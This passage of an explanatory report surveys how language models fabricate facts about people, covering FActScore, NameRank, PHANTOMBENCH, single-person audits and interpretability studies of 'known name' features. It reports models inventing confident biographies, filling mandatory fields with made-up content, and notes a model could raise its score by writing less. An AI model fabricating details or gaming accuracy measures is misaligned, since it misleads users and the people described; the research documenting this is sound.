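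The subject's fame mattered more than the choice of system. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most in web text to 16% for the rarest. In a biography of 35 facts, about 7 would be unsupported for the first group and 29 for the second. PerplexityAI uses search, but its precision still fell by half between the best-known and the least-known people. This was surprising because earlier research on short questions had found that systems with retrieval were about equally accurate on common and rare subjects.

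Because human checkers are expensive, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. One language model splits the text into individual facts, and another checks each fact against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The automatic estimates were within two percentage points of the human scores. Min and colleagues then used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Almost all later work relies on this kind of automatic checking.

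### How one error leads to another

In all three systems, precision was also markedly lower towards the end of a biography than at the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a biography usually opens with nationality and profession, which many documents mention, and then moves on to details that few documents contain. Second, one error can lead to others, as when the wrong birthplace made Hamburg's university a more likely choice for Varnholt.

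Suppose the chatbot confuses Varnholt with the engineer Ilse Varnhold and begins, "Ilse Varnholt is a civil engineer." The most probable next sentences now mention an engineering degree, a construction firm and a prize for bridge design, all of which would have been unlikely after "soil chemist". The model is also unlikely to correct itself, because biographers hardly ever retract their first line.

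For example, suppose the model gets the occupation right in 70% of its drafts. When it does, each of the next five facts has a 60% chance of being right, and when it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. On average, the later facts are then right 45% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1), instead of the 60% they would reach if the occupation were always right. Drafts with the right occupation average four correct facts out of six, while those with the wrong one average only half a correct fact. The model's overall precision is therefore 49%, but few of its drafts get about half their facts right.

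Models tend to get facts about the same subject right or wrong together, and a margin of error has to allow for this clustering. *It's All Training* (2026), which tests models on 500 subjects from Wikipedia, therefore resamples whole subjects rather than single facts.

Errors that spread also explain some of the irrelevant facts in the table above. Once a chatbot has wrongly credited Varnholt with the bridge, it may add that the bridge opened in 1998, which could be true but doesn't belong in her biography.

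It is harder to tell how much of the decline comes from errors leading to more errors and how much from details becoming rarer, because either would produce the same downward slope. Researchers could separate the two effects by correcting a false opening, letting the model continue from there, and counting the remaining errors.

### What the score leaves out

A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. The chatbot would have scored 75% if it had stopped after its first sentence about Varnholt, and 100% if it had written only that she is a chemist. It could also raise its average by declining to write about obscure people, since the average covers only the people it answers about. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they measure precision but not recall, the share of the important facts about a person that the text includes.

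Every fact also counts equally toward the score. The wrong birthplace lowers the score of Varnholt's biography as much as the imaginary bridge does, although the bridge gives her a different career. A false criminal conviction would lower it no more than a wrong middle name.

The score also depends on what the source contains. If Varnholt does have two daughters, the sentence about them still counts as an error, because her faculty page doesn't mention them. *It's All Training* separates these cases by labeling each fact as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Varnholt's birthplace would be contradicted, while the bridge and the daughters would be inconclusive. The headline score is still the share of supported facts, so an inconclusive fact lowers it as much as a contradicted one.

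Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the page where they should have appeared, such as a film that an actress's article did not list. The other ten were not clear factual errors. Five were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia, three were mistakes by the freelancers, one was off the subject, and in one Wikipedia contradicted itself. The sample is small, but it suggests a score in the seventies can understate the accuracy of a system that copies from good sources.

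### Newer models

OpenAI published biography results for several models in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). It took prompts from FActScore and had its o3 model list the factual claims in each answer. Other copies of o3 then looked up the claims on the web, ten at a time, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

Without web access, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made false claims 3.7% of the time, compared with 24.2% for o3 and 37.7% for o4-mini, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The o4-mini result fits its record on SimpleQA, where it guessed at nearly every question. With web access, GPT-5's rate fell to 1.0% and o3's to 5.7%, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

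An error rate of 3.7% still leaves errors in many biographies. A biography with 30 claims would contain 1.1 false ones on average. If errors were independent, 68% of such biographies would contain at least one, and about 26% would at an error rate of 1.0%. Because errors cluster, it is likely that the real shares are lower and that the faulty biographies contain more errors.

These figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3% in 2023. OpenAI's checker, itself an OpenAI model, considered only claims relevant to the question and searched the whole web, so it could confirm facts that Wikipedia lacks. In a separate check on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader about 75% of the time, and OpenAI judged that the grader was usually right when they disagreed. Still, the improvement is too large for differences in grading alone to explain.

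The same GPT-5 model answered 40% of the questions on SimpleQA incorrectly. A short question asks for a specific detail, while a model writing a biography can leave out details it hasn't stored. The people in FActScore are also notable enough to have Wikipedia articles. A low error rate in biographies therefore doesn't show how accurately a model will answer when someone asks for a particular date.

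### Dates, names, places and awards

Some kinds of detail go wrong more often than others. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) split model output into atomic facts with FActScore and used a program to tag the names, dates and numbers in each. They calculated how often each kind of detail appeared in a false fact. Numbers and dates had the highest rates, and the rates for people and works such as books and films were also notably high. These rates are slightly imprecise because the method counts every detail in a false fact, even the correct ones. If a model writes that someone won the wrong prize in the right year, the correct year still raises the rate for dates.

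Qiu and colleagues identified three patterns of error in these results. A model may attach a fact about one person or place to another, change a number, or invent a plausible detail. In this report's terms, the first is conflation and the third is fabrication. A changed number can come from either, or from a fact that the model stored but recalled incorrectly.

Two of PerplexityAI's errors from 2023 were close to the truth. It wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gave the date as November 2020. It also wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Both sentences have the right person and the right kind of event, so a reader would miss the errors in a quick check.

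Language models are not very good at catching such changes without a source. Qiu and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models whether each text contained an error. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 84%, and most scored between 50% and 70%. Answering "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always did so would have scored 50%. This is a good reason to give an automatic checker source documents along with the claim, as FActScore does.

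### One fact that nobody could guess

FActScore tests whatever a model writes about people who already have an encyclopedia article. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked whether a model has stored anything specific about a person at all. Their measure, NameRank, published in July 2026, covers 4,685 people and things in 54 groups, ranging from laureates and chefs to software packages. They asked 36 models the same question about each, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and several small models, and the models answered from memory.

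The question begins, "Tell me what you know about [name], who [context]". The context gives a role, an employer and a field, so that the model can tell people with the same name apart. The rest of the question limits the answer to about 150 words and tells the model to reply with the single word "unknown" if it doesn't recognise the name. An invented answer therefore can't be explained by the lack of a way to abstain.

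Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grades each answer against a reference text about the person. It gives credit only if the answer contains at least one specific, true fact about the person that the question did not supply and nobody could have guessed. Suppose the question describes Varnholt as a soil chemist in Germany, and she wrote a handbook on the marshes of the Baltic coast. "She has published widely on soil chemistry" would get no credit, and neither would "She is German". Naming the handbook would get full credit.

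A person's NameRank is the share of models that earn credit:

NameRank(e) = (1/36) × [rec₁(e) + rec₂(e) + … + rec₃₆(e)]

Here rec is 1 if the model's answer earns credit and 0 if it doesn't. If three models name the handbook, Varnholt scores 3/36, or 0.08. NameRank doesn't measure factual precision. An answer that names the handbook but gets her birthplace, university and family wrong counts as full recognition, although its factual precision is 25%.

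To find out what a model could score by luck, Li and Shi invented 41 people and things, wrote plausible descriptions of them, and ran the same test. Models scored 0.01 on average. They scored 0.06 on invented research papers, because a descriptive title reveals much of the content. Smaller models with public weights earned most of this credit.

| Group | NameRank | Models out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
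| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 | 35 |
| Turing Award laureates | 0.97 | 35 |
| Fields medallists | 0.96 | 35 |
| Originators of named AI methods | 0.65 | 23 |
| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 0.53 | 19 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 14 |
| Winners of the Putnam mathematics contest | 0.34 | 12 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 4 |
| Authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 | 4 |
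| Authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 3 |
| Invented people and things | 0.01 | 0 |

The ranking of the groups is more reliable than their exact scores. When Li and Shi replaced the judge with GPT-5.1 on a sample of answers, the score for researchers fell from 0.42 to 0.18 and the score for olympiad medallists from 0.12 to 0.03, but the ranking stayed the same. Two wordings of the question led to the same verdict in about 90% of cases. The name in the question accounted for 56% of the variation in the verdicts, and the choice of model for 9%.

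### Why a gold medal is not enough

Olympiad gold medals are rare, yet about seven in eight models could not give one specific fact about the average winner. Li and Shi's explanation is that models recognise people through named works that other people write about, such as a method, a program or a company. A medal produces one line in a list of results. People credited on a large model report are in the same position, because their names appear in a long roster and later articles are about the model.

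Works outscored their creators in seven of the ten pairs the researchers compared. For example, the software engineer Jiayi Weng scored 0.22, while Tianshou, a program Weng created, scored 0.78. The exceptions were well-known figures such as Andrej Karpathy, who scored 0.86 against 0.78 for his nanoGPT. Adding the work's name to the question did not raise the creator's score, which changed by −0.01 on average across 11 pairs.

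The list of medallists from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad allows a closer test because all 103 took the same contest. Gold medallists averaged 0.10 for recognition, silver 0.03 and bronze 0.02, and within each tier, those with higher contest scores weren't better recognized. More than half of the bronze medallists weren't recognized by any model. The few medallists who stood out had gone on to careers that included published work. One of them is Bojie Li, the study's first author, who won bronze and had a recognition score of 0.22.

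This evidence is observational and can't fully separate the effect of named works from the effect of how much text exists about a person. The laureates are the weakest support because people who win a Nobel Prize are often already well known. The gaps in the table are also approximate, because the prize groups come from a run in which smaller samples of researchers and olympiad medallists scored 0.46 and 0.19, respectively.

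Models don't recognise everyone who appears in their training data. Of the 36 models, those that finished training after OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card recognised its authors no more often (0.04) than those that finished before (0.05), even though later models are generally better at recognising people. This fits the earlier account of facts that appear only once.

At similar citation counts, computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than those at the University of California's Irvine and San Diego campuses. Li and Shi attribute this difference to the amount of English text associated with each department. They also found that faculty in the United States averaged 0.64 and faculty in China 0.33, but the figure for China is based on eight people. Li had earlier found that researchers with common East Asian surnames were about half as likely to be recognised. A shared name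 makes it harder for a model to attach facts to the right person and can lead it to merge two people.

News events give the clearest measure of fame, because Wikipedia records how many people read about them. Li and Shi tested 258 events from 2021 to 2023. Recognition rose from 0.61 for the least-read tenth of events to 0.95 for the most-read tenth. A high peak of interest predicted recognition much better than long-lasting interest did, presumably because most articles about an event appear when interest peaks.

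### Models that decline and models that always answer

A model scores 0 on NameRank whether it replies "unknown" or writes 150 words of fiction, although these outcomes are very different for the person concerned. Li and Shi found that some models often refused when they didn't recognise a name, while the rest always supplied a confident biography. Someone who asks about Varnholt could therefore get "unknown" from one chatbot and a complete, invented career from another, even when both have equally little stored about her.

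Across the study, the judge gave credit to 84,518 answers and no credit to 43,831 others that were not refusals. So when a model answered, it gave no fact that earned credit about a third of the time. Some of these uncredited answers were not false but only repeated the question or gave generalities, such as the usual duties of a professor.

As news events became more obscure, models refused more often, but their empty or false answers increased by more. For the least-read tenth of events, models earned credit in 61% of cases, refused in 12%, and answered without a creditable fact in the remaining 27%. For the most-read tenth, that last figure was only about 4%.

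A reader who has a general idea of someone's work can't easily tell the false biographies from the true ones. Li and Shi used a standard measure to score how close each answer was in meaning to the reference text. Answers that received credit averaged 0.88 and those that didn't averaged 0.80, and the two sets overlapped heavily. An invented biography of a computer scientist still describes the right field, with plausible topics and employers. The most extreme cases were confident, wholly fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

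### Questions about things that don't exist

Invented subjects make fabrication easy to detect, because any description of them is false. NameRank used only a few dozen. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses more than 60,000, made by recombining parts of real names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike". It was released in June and later extended to newer models. Jung and Gonen kept only names with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% might exist, but removing those didn't change the findings.

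The collection covers technical terms, events, places and creative works, but no people. It is still relevant to biographies because its questions resemble those that people ask about a life. Some are directly about whether the thing exists, while others are about what it is, when it began or where it took place, which assumes that it exists. The table shows how often five models failed to abstain when asked about invented events, places and works.

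| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 31.7% | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

The three Gemini models usually abstained when asked whether something existed. They fabricated answers two to four times as often when asked where it was. A question such as "Where did Varnholt receive her medal?" carries the same risk if she never received one. Google's newer Flash models did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on most questions, although 3.6 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash on all four. Google has since released Gemini 4.

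The newer Gemini models invented places about twice as often as dates. One possible reason is that the name of an event often contains a place, which the model can use as a starting point for its answer. The difference does not show that dates are more reliable in a real biography, because Jung and Gonen measured how readily a model answers at all, while Qiu and colleagues measured how often the details it gives are wrong.

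Other tests of false premises support the same conclusion. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's own results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 76.0% of the time. The best models do far better when a question invites them to admit ignorance. *Score Calculation*, a page from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test that asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of 200 invented species names on a scale from none to extensive. The leading models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of fewer than 1% of the names, while the weakest claimed it for about 65%.

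Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with real ones, both rare and common. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, a model's abstention rate on invented names correlated strongly with its rate on rare names (0.78) and only weakly with its rate on common ones (0.31). A model that readily describes an invented festival is therefore also likely to answer questions about a real but obscure one. Caution also has a drawback, since Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained most reliably on these questions, also abstained more than most models on common names.

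Web search often helps, because finding nothing strongly suggests that the thing doesn't exist. It helps less with rare subjects, where a search returns a few loosely related pages.

A chatbot can admit that it doesn't know something and still give false information in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false information in 11. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, the model Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017.

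## Accounts of one person's life checked against the record

Ilse Varnholt would know at once whether she has two daughters, though her faculty page doesn't show it. Two people have used this kind of knowledge to check what language models wrote about their own lives. One asked models for a short biography, and more than half of the models made at most two errors. The other used a chatbot to write a year of personal memories, and hardly any matched the record.

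### One biography from 33 models

For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus sent every model the same request, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and marked the false statements in the replies by hand. Monperrus is a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm. He isn't widely known and has no known namesakes, so a model can't confuse him with another Martin Monperrus. He collected the replies between April 2025 and February 2026, one per model, with randomness set to zero where possible.

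The study's summary mentions 29 models, but its full results list 33. Thirteen made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Six made one or two, seven made four or five, and seven made seven or more. Newer models weren't always more accurate, as GPT-5.1 made two errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four. Each model gave only one reply, so differences this small may be due to the wording of the request. Developers have since replaced all of these models with newer ones.

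| Detail | Truth | What some models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1981 | 1978 |
| University of doctorate | Rennes 1 | Lille; Bordeaux |
| Year of doctorate | 2008 | 2007; 2009 |
| Dissertation topic | Model-driven software engineering | Genetic algorithms; debugging; program analysis |
| Postdoctoral position | TU Darmstadt | McGill; Gothenburg; Inria |

As with Kalai's dissertation, the wrong values are all of the right type. Several models also placed him in research groups that don't exist and gave them acronyms, such as SWIT for "Software Improvement Technology". Other errors started from something true. One model credited him with a program that his former students wrote, and another changed the name of his real program, Astor, to "AstOrGen".

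Here too, a model could avoid errors by writing little. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, eight times that length, and made at least ten. Monperrus counted false statements but not true ones, so his results don't show what share of each reply's claims were true. Another model, Qwen3-235B, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct, though it told the reader nothing about him.

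### Letting a model mark the errors

Monperrus also tested whether a model could do the marking. He gave five models each biography along with a list of all the errors he had found across the replies, and asked which of them the biography contained. Two figures describe how well a judge does this. Precision is the share of the errors it flags that really are in the text, and recall is the share of the errors in the text that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

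F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a precision of 0.987 and a recall of 0.875, which gives an F1 of 0.93. Nearly everything it flagged was a real error, but it missed one error in eight. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything. If a tenth of the listed errors were in the text, flagging the whole list would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. The weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 of 0.29.

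The task is easier than fact-checking because the judge only has to match a text against a list of known errors. It can't find an error that isn't on the list. Gemini 3 Pro's own biography of Monperrus gave the wrong year for his doctorate and the wrong dissertation topic, and it wrongly included a postdoctoral position at McGill and the imaginary SWIT group. The model could recognise these errors only because Monperrus had already found them.

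Results about one computer scientist may not hold for other people. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) studied what eight models produce about ordinary people living in the European Union. According to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think*, participants judged 45% of GPT-4o's top guesses about them correct. The model did best on sex or gender, at 94%, and worst on height, date of birth and weight. A first name often reveals someone's gender, so a model can score well there without any stored facts about the person. Accuracy was 61% for details that participants had made visible online and 32% for the rest.

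### A year of memories

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) exam, ines a gift book that Heather Renze, the eighth employee of the note-taking app company Evernote, drafted with ChatGPT models in July and August 2025. The book had 366 daily entries of about 540 words, each telling a first-person anecdote from her life and drawing a lesson from it. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. The models did not receive her records.

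In July 2026, an AI auditor compared the central scene of each entry with those records, which included two memoirs, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and a dated music catalogue. The audit left out her ChatGPT conversations because they could not be used as evidence for what they had produced. The auditor gave each day one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
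| Verified | The record confirms the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record to tie it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

The last three rows add up to the study's main result, that the record did not support the central scene on 354 of the 366 days (96.7%). Some of these scenes may have happened without anyone writing them down, so 96.7% is not the share that were false. The record contradicted the central scene on only 19 days.

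Several of the false scenes were based on real parts of Renze's life. She once lived on a sailboat in Mexico and in a motorhome at Disney World, and the audit verified an entry about both. In other entries, the motorhome stay became a family trip with children she doesn't have, and the sailboat became an ocean-going vessel. One contradicted entry contains the line "I started sailing across oceans and the weather didn't care". She also survived a car accident as a teenager, but several entries describe a crash in adulthood that put her in hospital.

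The study's main weakness is that Renze, the person best placed to judge, ruled on only four points herself. One ruling upheld claims about her education that the audit had flagged as false. Two more AI raters each reassessed 60 days and agreed with the original audit on whether the scene was verified for 95% and 98% of those days. This agreement is limited evidence that the audit was reliable. The original audit had verified only one of the second rater's 60 scenes, so that rater agreed on 59 by verifying none.

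The finer verdicts are much less reliable. For example, according to one entry, Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The original auditor called this unverified because no record gives the figure, while both later raters called it weak because she did work there. In later ratings of 60-day samples, the share of days rated weak ranged from 27% to 82%. The raters also disagreed about which claims were false. In the first rater's sample, the original auditor had marked two days as contradicted and the rater marked six, but they agreed on only one.

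An AI model also drafted the paper, and an outside reviewer caught an early version wrongly describing the verdicts as entirely human work. Renze is the subject, the author and the person who commissioned the audit, so a blinded check by people would make the results more convincing. She proposes one as future work.

In August 2026, Renze also gave two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the original inputs for 60 of the days. Neither produced a verified scene. Renze then reran GPT-5.4 with excerpts from her records and an instruction to use only supported material and to say when it didn't know. This time, ten of the 60 scenes were verified and the other 50 (83.3%) were unsupported.

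Better retrieval might have helped more. The program chose excerpts by searching for up to six words from the day's quotation, so a quotation about patience could bring up any line containing that word, whether or not it told a story. The raters also saw only excerpts found by keyword, so they could fail a true scene if the search missed the passage supporting it.

### How the request invites invention

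Monperrus's request left the content open, so a model could give only his field and employer, or say that it had little reliable information. Renze's request required a personal anecdote to go with each quotation. An anecdote needs a setting, other people, an event and often some dialogue, and even a well-documented life has few records of these. A model can still produce one by placing a real employer or a real boat in a scene that never took place. It would be more honest to admit not knowing what happened, but few memoirs include such admissions.

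Some researchers call this confabulation, meaning the model fills gaps with a self-consistent story. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) explored whether it could help historians. They built timelines for 156 little-documented people from an archive of Black writing, removed one event at a time, and asked models to reconstruct it. The best model came close to the meaning of the real event in up to 59.7% of cases. An invented scene can therefore resemble what happened, which makes it harder to spot. A close resemblance would still not have been enough for Renze's audit.

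The two studies of a single life can't show how much the request matters, because they also differ in their subjects and in what counted as a failure. Monperrus looked for false statements, while Renze looked for scenes that the record confirmed. Experiments that change only the request provide better evidence.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a social media post and its reply count, but not the text of the replies, then asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose or filled in a form. One version of the form let them enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field blank, and the other required an answer in every field. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

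| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction when writing prose, but it always invented one when a form required it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in that form, and Claude Opus 4.8 usually refused too. The form made less difference for most of the other models because they already invented reactions in prose. Giving the smaller models an option to avoid stating a reaction also made little difference because they rarely used it.

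In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. It made up the customer's mood every time, because that field offered only a fixed list of moods. In the quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quote was available. Usman's examples were artificial and none concerned a person's life story, but a memoir template also has a required slot for an anecdote.

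Requests for ordinary prose can have the same effect. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job, a hobby and something a pet had done. The models then completed six tasks, and another model checked each claim they made about the person. The table shows the share of claims that were based on a stereotype or on nothing.

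| Task | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Plan a weekend | 38.7% |
| Say what causes the person most stress | 39.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Describe the person's home | 57.8% |

The models could base a gift on a stated hobby, but they could infer almost nothing about someone's home from three facts. The letters of recommendation had the highest share of outright fabrication, at 40.4%, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the conventions of the genre. Such letters have to praise specific achievements, and the models had not been given any. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, with their evidence, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were incorrect, so the models could separate evidence from guesswork much better than their letters suggest.

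Code requests show a similar pattern. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on requests involving software that doesn't exist. The models fabricated least when the request sounded like an open question from a person. The request predicted the outcome more than twice as well as the choice of model did.

Asking for a longer biography also makes it less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' study. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

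To test whether early errors caused the decline, the researchers put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, in the first sentence and had the model continue. The accuracy of the rest of the biography barely changed. The amount the model had to write on one topic mattered more. Biographies with 200 words each on early life and career were 88.3% accurate, compared with 86.0% for 400 words on either topic alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and then uses less reliable ones. Their test doesn't rule out a larger effect from a more serious early error, since a wrong profession would change more of the biography than a wrong birth date.

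A longer request can also make a model miss facts it is able to recall. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small open models the same questions one at a time and in groups of five. Almost all did better with single questions. Within a group, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. When a model answered a question correctly in only one format, it was usually when the question was asked alone.

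## Inside the model: recognising a name without knowing the facts

How much a model invents depends on the name in the request as well as on the request's form. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked two questions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model apologised and replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. When they asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

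The model therefore declined to answer about the stranger but gave a conflated answer about the celebrity. Lindsey and colleagues work at Anthropic, so they could look for the reason in the model's internal computations.

### What a feature is

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that appears when the text involves a particular thing, such as Texas, a first name or a question with a false premise. Researchers find features by training a second program to break the activations down into a large set of patterns, only a few of which are present at any moment. They then read passages in which a pattern is strong and judge how to label it, and the labels are often rough.

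Lindsey and colleagues built a partial copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features. For each prompt, they diagrammed which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the next token. Because the copy is inexact, the diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they strengthened or suppressed a group of features in the real model and checked whether the reply changed as the diagram predicted.

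### Declining by default

Outside the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves like a base model. It completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. Post-training discourages such guesses in the chat format, where the researchers found the following process.

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features. The same features are active when an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information, and they push the reply towards "I apologize".
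2. A personal name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates other features, which push the reply towards naming a sport.
4. If the model recognises the name, features tied to that person activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

For Batkin, the fourth step fails, and the model is pushed more strongly towards apologising than towards naming a sport. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, the fourth step works and the model replies "Basketball". In a chat, the model therefore declines to answer by default, unless it recognises the name.

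Invented numbers can show how this goes wrong. Suppose the push to decline starts at 5, the push to answer is 3, and the stronger one determines the reply. An unfamiliar name subtracts nothing from the 5, so the model declines. Jordan's name subtracts all 5, so the model answers. A less famous name might subtract only 3, leaving 2 against 3, so the model still answers. Whether the model has stored the particular fact in the question doesn't affect the result.

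### A familiar name and a missing fact

Several of the "known" features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. For comparison, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. None of the "known answer" features was active, and the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

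By changing the strength of the "known" features, the researchers could produce the error or remove it.

| Question | Ordinary reply | Change to the "known" features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declined | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
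| A paper by Josh Batson | Declined | Strengthened | A false answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Suppressed heavily | Declined |

The name matters so much partly because the model has to begin its reply before it has produced any title. Once it has written "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", only a title fits, and a famous paper from his field is a likely choice. The researchers conclude that the model in effect guessed from the familiar name that it could name a paper.

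If this account is right, a model is most likely to invent facts about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has stored little information. This would fit the most extreme fabrications Li and Shi reported, which were about little-known researchers with common names, because a model may recognise a common name whoever it belongs to. But nobody traced the cause of those errors, so the connection is a guess.

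The tracing has gaps. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the diagram suggested that it might be. The changes that did work were much larger than the features' ordinary variation. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are ones where it succeeded. The Karpathy question is their only detailed trace of a hallucination that occurred without the researchers altering the model's features.

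### The same signal in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic had already found something similar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and reproduced their main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

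They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features for unfamiliar names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. The best features worked for all four types of subject and were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and its counterpart was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and a made-up "Turquoise Submarine" showed the same contrast.

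Changing these features changed the replies here too. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time, and removing it from the model's computations made refusals much rarer. When the researchers strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer a question about. But overall, this change lowered the refusal rate only slightly, and all the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

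Ferrando and colleagues add two points to Anthropic's account. First, the features they found in the base model controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining had already produced a signal for familiar names, and post-training connected it to refusal. Second, the signal affects recall as well as refusal. Parts of the model called attention heads copy information between tokens, and some of them retrieve a subject's details from its name. These heads drew less on unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less even on familiar ones. An unfamiliar name could therefore make a stored fact harder to retrieve. That might contribute to the poor recall of obscure facts that Calderon and colleagues measured, although neither study tested this.

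The researchers also asked the models directly whether they were sure they knew a given player or film. The models tended to answer "yes" even for unknown subjects, so asking them is a poor way to detect the signal.

### Models that register a stranger and answer anyway

A signal for unfamiliar names prevents errors only if the model acts on it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. A simple classifier read each model's activations at the end of the question, before the model replied. Given one real name and one invented name, the classifier for the largest model in each family rated the real one as more familiar 86% to 93% of the time. Spelling may explain part of this result, because a classifier that saw only the letters of the names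 scored up to 79%.

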